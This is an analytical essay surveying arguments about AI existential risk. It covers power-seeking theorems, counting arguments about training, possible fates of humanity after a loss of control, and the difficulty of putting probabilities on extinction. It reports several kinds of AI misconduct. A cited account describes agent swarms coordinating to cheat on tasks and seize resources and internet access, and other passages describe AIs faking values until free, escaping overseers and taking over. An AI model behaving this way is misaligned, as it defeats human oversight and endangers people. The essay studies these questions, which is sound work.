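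*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines mathematical results that people cite as proof that AI will seek power. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals (goal realization), that many intelligent agents would pursue it (goal pursuit), and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently (catastrophic goal pursuit). Only the last supports the argument, and he thinks these theorems establish something weaker, for example that an agent would tend to keep its options open. He illustrates the difference with money, which would help him with many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

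Thorstad's example is a good one, but it also shows how much depends on the next premise. He doesn't rob the bank because he cares about the people he would hurt. An AI whose goals leave people out would have no such reason. Fear of punishment stops many less scrupulous people from robbing banks, but *AI Survival Stories* doubts that humans could deter AIs vastly more powerful than themselves, since deterrence needs some balance of power. Gallow warns against assuming that a superintelligence would give up little by seeking power, because what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. He seems right about scruples and about time, which matters a great deal to the milk deliverer. He is less convincing about the risk of failure, which tends to fall with skill whatever the goal.

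Evidence about real systems would help more than arguments from random desires or bank robbers, and Gallow ends by calling for more empirical work. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of AI agents that coordinated over the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence for goal pursuit, because the agents sought resources even though their tasks were ordinary. It is weak evidence about catastrophic goal pursuit, because agents that grab computing power to pass a test may still be far from willing to sacrifice humanity for it.

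### How many goals leave people out

MIRI concedes that predicting the specifics of a superintelligence's behavior "seems impossible today" but denies that this is a reason for optimism. It compares people who think good and bad outcomes are equally likely because nobody knows the details to a lottery player who thinks his odds are even because he will either win or lose. MIRI argues that most possible goals would be very bad for people, so a bad outcome is more likely than a good one.

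This is a counting argument, and *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form. Many more goals are incompatible with human survival than compatible with it, so without a good reason to expect a compatible goal, people should expect an incompatible one. Counting gives the odds in a lottery because every ticket is equally likely to be drawn, but training may not make every goal equally likely.

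In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power. The argument is that training will probably produce schemers because a schemer could have any of a huge variety of goals. Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. For example, a network that takes ten yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible input combinations. If it trains on 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and 2²⁴, or about 17 million, rules fit the training data perfectly but differ on those 24. Only one of these rules is right every time. If training were equally likely to produce each rule, the network would on average do no better than guessing on the new cases. In practice, when the right answers follow a simple pattern, networks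 usually do much better, because training strongly favors some rules over others.

Alexander Turner, who led the work on one of the power-seeking theorems that Thorstad criticizes, has also turned against such arguments. He believes that alignment research rests partly on "fundamentally confused ideas", including prominent arguments of this kind.

The objection defeats the bare count, but it doesn't show that training favors goals that are good for people. That depends on what training actually produces, and the evidence is mixed. Grace points out that image generators learned what human faces look like and hardly ever leave off the nose. If an AI learned human values as well as that, its errors might be no bigger than the differences between decent people. Grace adds that nobody knows how closely an AI's values must match human values to avoid disaster, so showing that alignment will be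 imperfect doesn't establish that disaster will follow.

Other cases look worse. Bales and colleagues describe an AI trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters, and kept collecting them even where there were no monsters. MIRI makes a similar point about evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that once served them well but now draws them to junk food. In both cases the learner did well in training but learned the wrong thing. Grace also accepts that if training produced an AI that understood its situation and faked the right values until it was free, its real values could be almost anything. Much therefore depends on whether training errors are like slightly blurred faces or like the shields, and researchers cannot yet say which to expect from a superintelligence.

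The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have suggested another possibility, that the AI would correct its own goals, because a system that surpasses humans at everything would surpass them at ethics too and would see that turning people into paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that being able to consider a claim is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. A Go-playing AI for which "better" means only "more games of Go won" will reject the claim that killing people is worse than not killing them, other things being equal, and it will be right by its own standard. Häggström admits that he cannot settle what would happen if there were moral truths that did not depend on anyone's goals. Bales and colleagues point out that clever humans have threatened large parts of humanity without correcting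 their goals in this way.

A loss of control would itself be evidence about the system's goals. Suppose only 5% of superintelligent systems would have bad goals, meaning goals that leave people out, and that these would escape human control 40% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Out of 1,000 systems, 20 of the 50 with bad goals would escape, as would 19 of the other 950, so more than half of the escaped systems would have bad goals. The figures are invented, but an AI that has fought off its overseers is more likely to have bad goals than one picked at random. Someone who rejects every counting argument could therefore still have reason to be alarmed by an escape.

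### Saying that it is unpredictable and that it will kill everyone

Critics sometimes accuse people like Yudkowsky of contradicting themselves by claiming both that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do and that it will kill everyone. Yudkowsky's side replies that the first claim is about the AI's actions and the second is about one broad feature of the result, which people can predict without knowing the actions. Similarly, a chess player facing Deep Blue could not predict its moves but could predict that it would win.

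That position is consistent, but here it needs an extra premise that the chess player gets for free. Deep Blue's opponent knows the goal. People who do not know the AI's goal have to claim that nearly all the goals it is at all likely to have would turn out badly for them. Let *q* be the probability that its goals leave people out. If people lose out 95% of the time when they do and 10% of the time when they do not, the overall chance that people lose out is

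0.95 × *q* + 0.10 × (1 − *q*).

This comes to about 87% if *q* is 90%, and 27% if *q* is 20%. Neither answer requires forecasting any particular action, so it is possible to be confident about the result without knowing the moves. But the answer depends mostly on *q*, and the difficulty of predicting a smarter mind's moves is not evidence about *q*. Someone who argues "we cannot predict it, so it will kill us" has left out the premise that *q* is high.

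The 95% figure depends partly on the AI's actions being unpredictable. If people could foresee how a hostile AI would attack, they could prepare, and the figure might be much lower. MIRI argues that defenders could anticipate a hundred novel kinds of attack and still have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Unpredictability makes a badly motivated superintelligence more dangerous without making bad motives more likely.

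Someone who thinks the AI's goals and the results of its actions are as unpredictable as its next move cannot consistently say that everyone will die, or that things will probably be fine. MIRI avoids this contradiction by making a definite claim about what most of the AI's possible goals have in common, even though it says nobody can name the actual one.

A consistent position can still be wrong. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that the book relies on an analogy with evolution and offers no theory that data could refute. Anyone who doubted that Deep Blue would win could watch it play, but MIRI thinks that no comparable test exists for a superintelligence. An AI that has no real chance of taking over may behave well only for that reason, just as someone who wants to abuse power will behave well in a board game while others are watching.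 This is a good reason not to be much reassured by an AI's good behavior, but it is not evidence of bad goals, since an AI with good goals would pass the same tests. MIRI's figure of more than 90% therefore has to rest on its account of how training shapes goals, where the evidence is more mixed than for any other part of the argument.

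## What could happen to people after a loss of control

If a superintelligence's goals left people out, everyone might die, or people might live in comfort under a system that ignored their opinions. Writers have also described futures in which the AI leaves people alone, trades with them, keeps them captive or governs them well. Different things would have to be true of the AI for each outcome to happen.

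### Extinction, intended or not

In a statement quoted in *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), MIRI warns that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations". To kill people as an end in itself, an AI would need a preference about them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that an AI could acquire one because humans are prominent in its training, but he thinks this is unlikely. It is easier to see why an AI might kill people as a means to something else, such as stopping them from building a rival. Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would find killing people easier than watching them forever. This motive requires only that people still pose some threat.

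An AI could also kill people even if its goals didn't require their deaths. Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people could burn plants and animals for fuel, and that any it spared would freeze once it surrounded the sun to collect solar energy. Some people suggest that it might mine asteroids instead, but Soares replies that it could do both, as long as the living world holds more energy than the AI would use to collect it. His argument assumes that the AI has large ambitions and no concern for people at all, and his critics mostly dispute the second assumption.

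*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans according to who, if anyone, intended the killing. It may be unintended, or intended by states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. An event that fits several categories goes into the first one that matches.

A story illustrates each category, and only the last category requires an AI that intends to kill people. In the unintentional category, robots with legal rights become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to attack automatically when an enemy crosses a red line, and leaders find it hard to stop the escalation without looking weak. In other stories,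 a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, and terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in a simulated world until they have worked out the problems.

The five categories cover every possibility by definition, so the list is complete even if nobody has imagined most of the ways those outcomes could come about. The "unintentional" category, for example, could include any number of unknown mechanisms. The list also doesn't show how likely each category is.

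The line between intended and unintended killing is also less clear when the killer is an AI. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI with intent to kill, two AI systems seize the internet and win a war with the help of human allies. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AI companions. Once robots can run the economy by themselves, the AIs harvest the remaining people for building material and fuel. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional killing, but these AIs use people's bodies for much the same reason as Soares's indifferent AI does.

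### Surviving without a say

Causing extinction is much harder than causing a disaster, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* People live all over the planet, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so even the collapse of civilization would not necessarily kill everyone. Their failure-mode analysis traces the steps toward a catastrophe and identifies the safeguards that would have to fail at each. Besides extinction and irreversible collapse, it considers permanent disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may be numerous and prosperous.

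Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have from whether they could get it back. *H* is people's influence at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing their influence permanently, given some hazardous process. An occupied country whose allies are about to free it might have an *H* near 0 and a high *Q*. A society that lets AI systems run its banks and power grid might still have a fairly high *H*, because the systems do what people ask. But its *Q* could be low if nobody remembers how to run the banks and grid without AI. Delegating decisions to AI is therefore not disempowerment as long as people keep the means to take those decisions back.

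People could lose their influence in this way even if no AI wanted power. The AI systems would only need to be useful enough for people and institutions to keep relying on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which AI systems produce culture mainly for one another, faster than people can follow, and human participation amounts to little more than "behavioral management".

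In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales considers what would follow if AI systems actively seized power. He uses "disempowerment" more broadly than Sienicki and Sienicki and describes three forms of it. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

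Bales warns against assuming that people must lose power whenever AI gains it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more, but the patients can do more too. According to the argument from instrumental convergence, an AI would seek this kind of power, the ability to get things done. Power over other people is different because someone must always be subject to it. It takes a further argument to show that an AI that can do a great deal would also rule people.

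An AI would have a reason to rule people only if it benefited from their labor or had something to fear from them. A weak system could not rule them, and a very strong one might have no reason to, so domination depends on abilities in a range that Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". He is not sure that such a range exists. Incapacitation and disenfranchisement become more plausible if the AI's goals cover large scales and long periods. A trading system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might work people as hard as it could and treat even minor interference as a threat. A system that only has to advise on one trade within the next minute has no reason to control civilization.

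Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative. A superintelligence that people could not stop would have much of that power, but its goals might not be broad enough to lead to such disempowerment.

### Neglect, trade and captivity

Bales suggests that an AI that had moved beyond the Goldilocks zone might leave people alone, particularly if its goals were narrow. People would then have lost control of the AI but would still run their own affairs. Soares's indifferent AI would not leave them alone, because it wants the sun's energy and doesn't want rivals. An AI would therefore do so only if its plans were modest and it had little to fear from whatever people built next. The outcome would also depend on any other AIs that held power. If only some of them wanted rapid industrial growth,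 Greenblatt expects that it would happen anyway unless the others coordinated with them or fought them.

Trade is another possibility. Bales points out that nations often get what they want by trading, because war harms even the winner. If an AI attacked people, they could try to shut it down, use weaker AI systems they still controlled against it, or ally with its rivals. The physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which Conn (2017) summarizes in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, includes a "libertarian utopia" where property rights let humans and superintelligences coexist peacefully.

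Soares answers that a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner, and that the number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the automobile. Bales's argument is stronger for an AI with a modest lead, which still has something to lose in a fight, than for a superintelligence that people already cannot stop. Property rights would not protect people much either unless someone could enforce them against the stronger side.

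The horses that remain are mostly kept because some people like having them around. An AI might keep people for a similar reason. Foro CILAC's *The 12 scenarios in which we could live* describes Tegmark's "zookeeper" scenario, in which AIs keep a few humans for entertainment, as people keep endangered pandas. Soares thinks it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the recordings to aliens.

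Even an AI that cared about people might look after them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book. An AI might grant every wish, and so destroy humanity the first time someone wished for that. It might satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them because they are the most numerous animal. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. They argue that an AI would look after people well only if it cared about them in just the right way, which they consider a narrow target.

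### How many people would die

Greenblatt has tried to quantify some of these possibilities in what he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, rather than acquiring it through honest trade, he expects about half of the people now alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

The largest part of his estimate comes from industrial expansion, which could boil the oceans or destroy the living world for materials. An AI with no reason to spare people would kill them in the process. But sparing them would be cheap. Greenblatt thinks it would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of the resources that the AI could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to pay this, because it cared a little or because others, such as aliens,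 would reward it. He also gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or was racing its rivals. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or about 70%. He then allows for AIs that care more than slightly and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

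The takeover itself could also be deadly. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of the population, with a 5% chance of killing everybody. An active desire to kill people adds perhaps a 4% chance of extinction. Putting all this together, he estimates that if humanity does not go extinct, about 35% of people die anyway. The expected share of deaths is then

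0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, had already suggested a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people. Greenblatt's figure is instead the expected share of people who die. Christiano estimates that killing humanity would gain an AI only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he says most human societies would spend that share on all sorts of things, including treating fictional characters well. He suspects that most minds have similarly messy preferences, and he doesn't see how anyone can be confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all.

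Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict among powerful AIs. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days to spare people, but an AI at war could lose most of what it hopes to win. A relatively weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them.

Soares replied that he does not expect long fights over resources, because a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he thinks it would then build an improved imitation of them, which he counts as killing them. His essay was about a completely indifferent AI, and he was not claiming with high confidence that humanity would get no future at all. Whether an AI would be indifferent is a separate question, and he thinks making one care even a tiny bit is almost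 as hard as the whole alignment problem.

Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into extremely different people without their informed consent, so the disagreement is not mainly about what counts as death. The more important question is whether an AI that cared slightly about people would give up anything for them. A reader's comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. Similarly, if preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy, an AI might prefer the galaxy, even if it was only a billionth of what the AI could reach.

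Greenblatt answers that he means enough concern for an AI to give up a small fraction of its resources, however much it could otherwise use them to achieve. He says even relatively utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This shows that such concern is possible, but it is evidence about humans, and another reader objects that Greenblatt is generalizing from one example. Death is nearly certain only if the AI has no concern for people or just the shopper's kind, and nobody yet knows how to tell what kind of concern, if any, training would produce.

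Greenblatt also notes that coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Other readers reply that coup leaders usually want a population to rule, while an AI might not. Greenblatt's stronger argument is that an AI still gathering strength may do better to delay mass killing, because it could provoke resistance. This would protect people only until the AI had won.

### What people could no longer correct

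The outcomes differ greatly in who survives, but much less in who has the last word.

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Who decides? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction as a goal | No | The AI | No |
| Extinction as a side effect | No | The AI, without regard for people | No |
| Survival without influence | Yes, perhaps in comfort | AI systems | No |
| Captivity or managed care | Some or all of them | The AI | Only if the AI allows it |
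| Neglect | Yes, while the AI's projects spare them | People, in their own affairs | They cannot stop the AI if it changes course |
| Trade or coexistence | Yes, while the AI gains from it | Both sides, but the AI can back out | Only if the AI agrees |
| Benevolent rule | Yes | The AI, for people's benefit | Only if the AI agrees |

Whether people would be alive and well is an open question, but in all of these futures they could not correct the AI if it turned out to be wrong. This is knowable partly because it is what losing control means. The definition does not specify how far the loss extends beyond the AI itself. However, a superintelligence that nobody can stop could interfere in almost anything, so people would keep their remaining freedoms only as long as it let them. In the case of neglect, they could still repeal a bad law or replace a bad government, but only if the AI did not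 object.

Benevolent rule is a harder case because some people deny that losing control would be a harm. In Tegmark's "benevolent dictator" scenario, as Conn summarizes it, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is good. Bales borrows the example of an honorable basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play, with their consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say this coach disempowers the team. Bales also leaves open whether human disempowerment might sometimes be desirable, and he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's.

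One reply draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites. On this view, someone who could interfere with you at will, without having to answer to you, dominates you even if they never interfere. People under a kind AI would therefore already have lost something important. This will not persuade anyone who cares only about how well people's lives go.

Even someone with that view should worry about mistakes. The coach's players can complain to the club or quit, but people under an AI's rule could do neither unless it let them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that governs by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even as people outgrow them. A well-meaning AI that had locked in the prevailing values of 1700 might have kept slavery.

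People who had lost control of a benevolent AI would have no remedy when they thought it was making a mistake and it disagreed. It might listen to their complaints and change course when they persuaded it, but if it always stopped when they told it to, they would still be in control of it.

People might also be unable to tell whether their ruler was benevolent. The survivors in Critch and Tsimerman's story had pleasant lives until the AIs no longer needed them. Public approval would be weak evidence too, because an AI might have manipulated people into giving it. Kulveit and colleagues warn of manipulation that could "reliably override human judgment and values".

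Still, people with full control also make terrible mistakes, and a good AI ruler might prevent more of them than it made. The harm from losing control would then depend on the AI's errors, which nobody could know in advance. Someone might reasonably accept that risk, as a patient accepts being unconscious during an operation, although the patient expects to wake up and can sue the surgeon if something goes wrong.

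## Can ignorance be turned into a probability?

There are no past cases from which to work out how often losing control of a superintelligence ends badly, as there are for a surgical operation. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover rests on his own judgment at nearly every step. Someone who distrusts such judgments might try to get a figure from ignorance alone, by giving every outcome the same chance.

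### Equal chances for what?

Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favor one over another. It works for an ordinary die because nobody has a reason to favor any face, so each gets 1/6. It also explains why many people give a probability of 1/2 to drawing a red ball from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls.

Suppose people lose control of a superintelligence and have no idea what comes next. The principle of indifference gives each possible outcome the same probability. If the possible outcomes are that humanity goes extinct or doesn't, extinction gets 50%. If they are extinction, survival without influence, captivity, neglect, trade and benevolent rule, extinction is one of six and gets about 17%. If the list then separates extinction as a goal from extinction as a side effect, extinction covers two of seven outcomes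 and its probability rises to about 29%, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

Treating every possible number of survivors, from zero to the whole population of about eight billion, as equally likely gives yet another answer. The chance that nobody survives is then about one in eight billion. Some forecasters count fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, but this raises the chance only to about one in 1.6 million.

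None of these divisions is neutral. The 50% comes only from the question having two possible answers, like the even odds that MIRI's lottery player gives himself. The list of six depends on which futures writers have named, and splitting trade into ten kinds of treaty would make humanity look safer. The even spread over survivors gives zero the same probability as each of billions of other numbers, although something that killed nearly everyone, such as the loss of sunlight, could easily kill the rest too. That is a good reason to reject the even spread, but it relies on knowledge about the world, which the principle was supposed to work without.

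The philosopher Bas van Fraassen described the general problem in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). In his example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters, and nobody knows anything else about them. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of 1 centimeter or less?

- Side lengths run from 0 to 2 cm, and 1 cm is halfway along, so the chance is 1/2.
- The area of a face runs from 0 to 4 square cm, and a cube with a 1 cm side has a face of 1 square cm, so the chance is 1/4.
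- Volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic cm, and the same cube has a volume of 1 cubic cm, so the chance is 1/8.

These are three descriptions of the same cubes. If someone spreads the probability evenly over the *n*th power of the length, the answer is (1/2)ⁿ, and the right choice of *n* gives any answer between 0 and 1. The same applies to the harm from an AI, which one person might measure in deaths and another in years of life lost.

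Defenders of the principle, such as the physicist Edwin Jaynes, reply that some problems have a symmetry that determines the right way to divide the possibilities. A die has one, because swapping two faces doesn't change how it rolls. But we need to know about dice to see this, and extinction and trade have no similar symmetry. Counting arguments about an AI's goals have the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide what counts as one goal.

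Two ways of dividing up the possibilities can also give the same probability at first but different probabilities after the same evidence. For the urn of a hundred red and black balls, one person might think every number of red balls from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Another might think each ball is equally likely to be red or black, whatever color the others are. Both put the probability that the first ball drawn is red at 1/2. If it is red, the first person raises the probability that the next ball is red to 2/3, while the second keeps it at 1/2. Similarly, two people who claim equal ignorance about AI could draw quite different conclusions from ten years without a disaster.

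### A range instead of a single number

Some philosophers and statisticians conclude that a person who knows very little should have a range of credences instead of a single one. The range includes every probability that their evidence does not rule out. For the urn, this might be everything from 0 to 1. For extinction after a loss of control, someone might say 1% to 60%.

Ranges of probability can distinguish known odds from ignorance when a single number can't. Someone who has counted fifty red and fifty black balls in an urn gives drawing red a probability of one half, and someone who has never looked into the urn might do the same. If both can give ranges, the first person still gives exactly one half, while the second gives a wider range.

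One problem with using a range arises when the person has to choose. Suppose one ticket pays $10 if the ball is red, another pays $10 if it is black, and each costs $4. To someone whose range for red runs from 0 to 1, either ticket might be worth anything from nothing to $10, so they may turn down both. Yet buying both for $8 would guarantee a $10 payout. Anyone with a single credence would buy at least one ticket, because red and black cannot both have a probability below 40%. The philosopher Adam Elga raised an objection of this kind in 2010. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person would consider both offers together, but this helps only if that person expects the second offer.

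A range of probabilities can also widen, or fail to move at all, when people get new evidence. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose someone whose range for extinction is 1% to 60% discovers something that is five times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. The 1% is odds of 1 to 99, which become 5 to 99, or about 5%. The 60% is odds of 3 to 2, which become 15 to 2, or about 88%. The range was 59 points wide and is now 83, so in one sense the evidence has left the person more unsure. Someone who expresses total ignorance as a range of every probability strictly between 0 and 1 can never learn anything, because that range will never move. However strong the evidence, some starting probability in the range is low enough to stay near zero.

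Giving a range also means defending two numbers instead of one. Someone who finds 20% too precise has to explain why the range starts at 1% and not at 0.5%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, a range of 1% to 60% doesn't settle whether to take it. Settling it requires a further rule, such as acting on the top of the range, and then the decision depends only on that number. A range is a more honest description of weak evidence than a single number, but it is less useful for deciding what to do.

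### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Most published figures come from people's judgment, not from any such rule. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these figures, because a state that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping developers from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a justification. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to companies using forecasts privately. If two forecasters announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, everybody would ask for their evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people have forgotten to do the same for AI forecasts.

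Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might persuade a skeptic. One is to point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a slightly different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can learn nothing from these about whether someone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that AI differs from the other cases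 in degree, because no reference class is uniquely correct.

A forecaster could also use a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to end civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no such theory, because its risks depend on technical progress and on how people govern it, and this lack of a theory has changed little since 2024. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that people lack even "clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes" of AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones in turn.

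That leaves personal judgment backed by a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody's record could show whether they are good at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. How many forecasts would it take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

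They assume that the true probabilities are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever actually happened. Call G's minimum ε, which is 0.01 here. The reasoning then goes:

1. G is wrong only about events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected score is better by an amount of the order of ε, so over all events F's average lead is of the order of ε².
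3. Luck makes the average score over *N* forecasts vary by about √(0.1/*N*).
4. F's lead stands out only if this variation is well below ε², which takes *N* of the order of 1/ε⁴.

If ε is 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, the lead is even smaller, and the number rises to about a trillion.

The result depends heavily on F and G forecasting different events, because most of the noise then comes from one of them getting luckier questions. If they forecast the same events, their scores differ only on the unlikely ones, and by the same kind of calculation roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A habit of overestimating rare events is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and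 Kapoor suggest. But the thousand questions would have to be about things like bank failures and volcanic eruptions, and success with those might not carry over to AI. The lack of similar cases is the more serious obstacle, and scoring more forecasts would not remove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. Logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to aim high. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside most reasons why forecasters might aim too low, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As the first commenter on the essay points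 out, the uncertainty applies to that claim too, and someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk is in a poor position to say which policies would raise it.

### Whether a decision implies a number

People who use these estimates often reply that nobody can avoid them, because acting without a number still implies one. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. Its expected benefit is greater than its cost if

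*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a loss of $1 trillion is acting as if the probability were below 0.1%. Its choice would make little sense to someone who thought the risk was 10%, even though officials may say they have made no estimate. If a choice depends on an estimate anyway, it seems better to state the estimate so that others can criticize it. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly defends assigning probabilities to unprecedented events, using the example of an approaching alien starship, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him on the principle.

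This reply is right that refusing to estimate a risk is not a way of staying neutral about it. But the government's refusal to take the precaution fits any probability from zero to 0.1%, so it implies only an upper limit. Even that limit holds only if officials expect the precaution to work. If they think it has only a 1% chance of preventing the loss, they could refuse it while believing that the risk is nearly 10%. They might also refuse because they think they have no right to impose the cost, whatever the expected benefit. And a person who follows some rule other than expected value need not have any single probability in mind.

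Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same commenter agrees but asks why the policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. That seems fair, and it would rule out many of the cheapest policies available to governments.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that many conversations about AI go wrong because people have different norms for stating probabilities. Some report whatever their best model of the future implies, even if it is 90%. Others follow what he calls Knightian norms and avoid extreme figures, because they expect that in an unfamiliar area they may be asking the wrong questions altogether. When someone from the first group says "90%", a person from the second may hear a claim to predict the future better than any human can. The two then argue about the theory of knowledge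 instead of AI.

Ngo proposes that people describe their reasons at a level both sides can discuss. Someone could say they have thought hard about the future of AI and see hardly any plausible way for people to survive. Listeners might translate this into 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on their norms, but any of them could ask why the other routes to survival seem closed. Likewise, someone who says the future is unknowable can give a specific reason, as Heninger and Johnson do for chaotic systems, and others can check how far it applies.

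The advice is good for conversations but less useful for decisions. An official who has to compare a risk with the cost of reducing it will eventually need to turn the reasons into something like a number. Ngo accepts that the difference in norms matters at some point, though he thinks it often makes little difference to what people should do. Some disagreements are also about method. Tyler Cowen, for example, doubts that anyone should reason about a new technology in this way, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky about more than how high the number should be.

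### Tournaments and surveys

The best-known attempt to collect careful estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, whose record of unusually accurate forecasts was mostly in near-term politics and economics. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

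Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 today, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.24%, although that group had only five people. Hadshar warns against reading too much into the pattern, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and talk to each other a lot.

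By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

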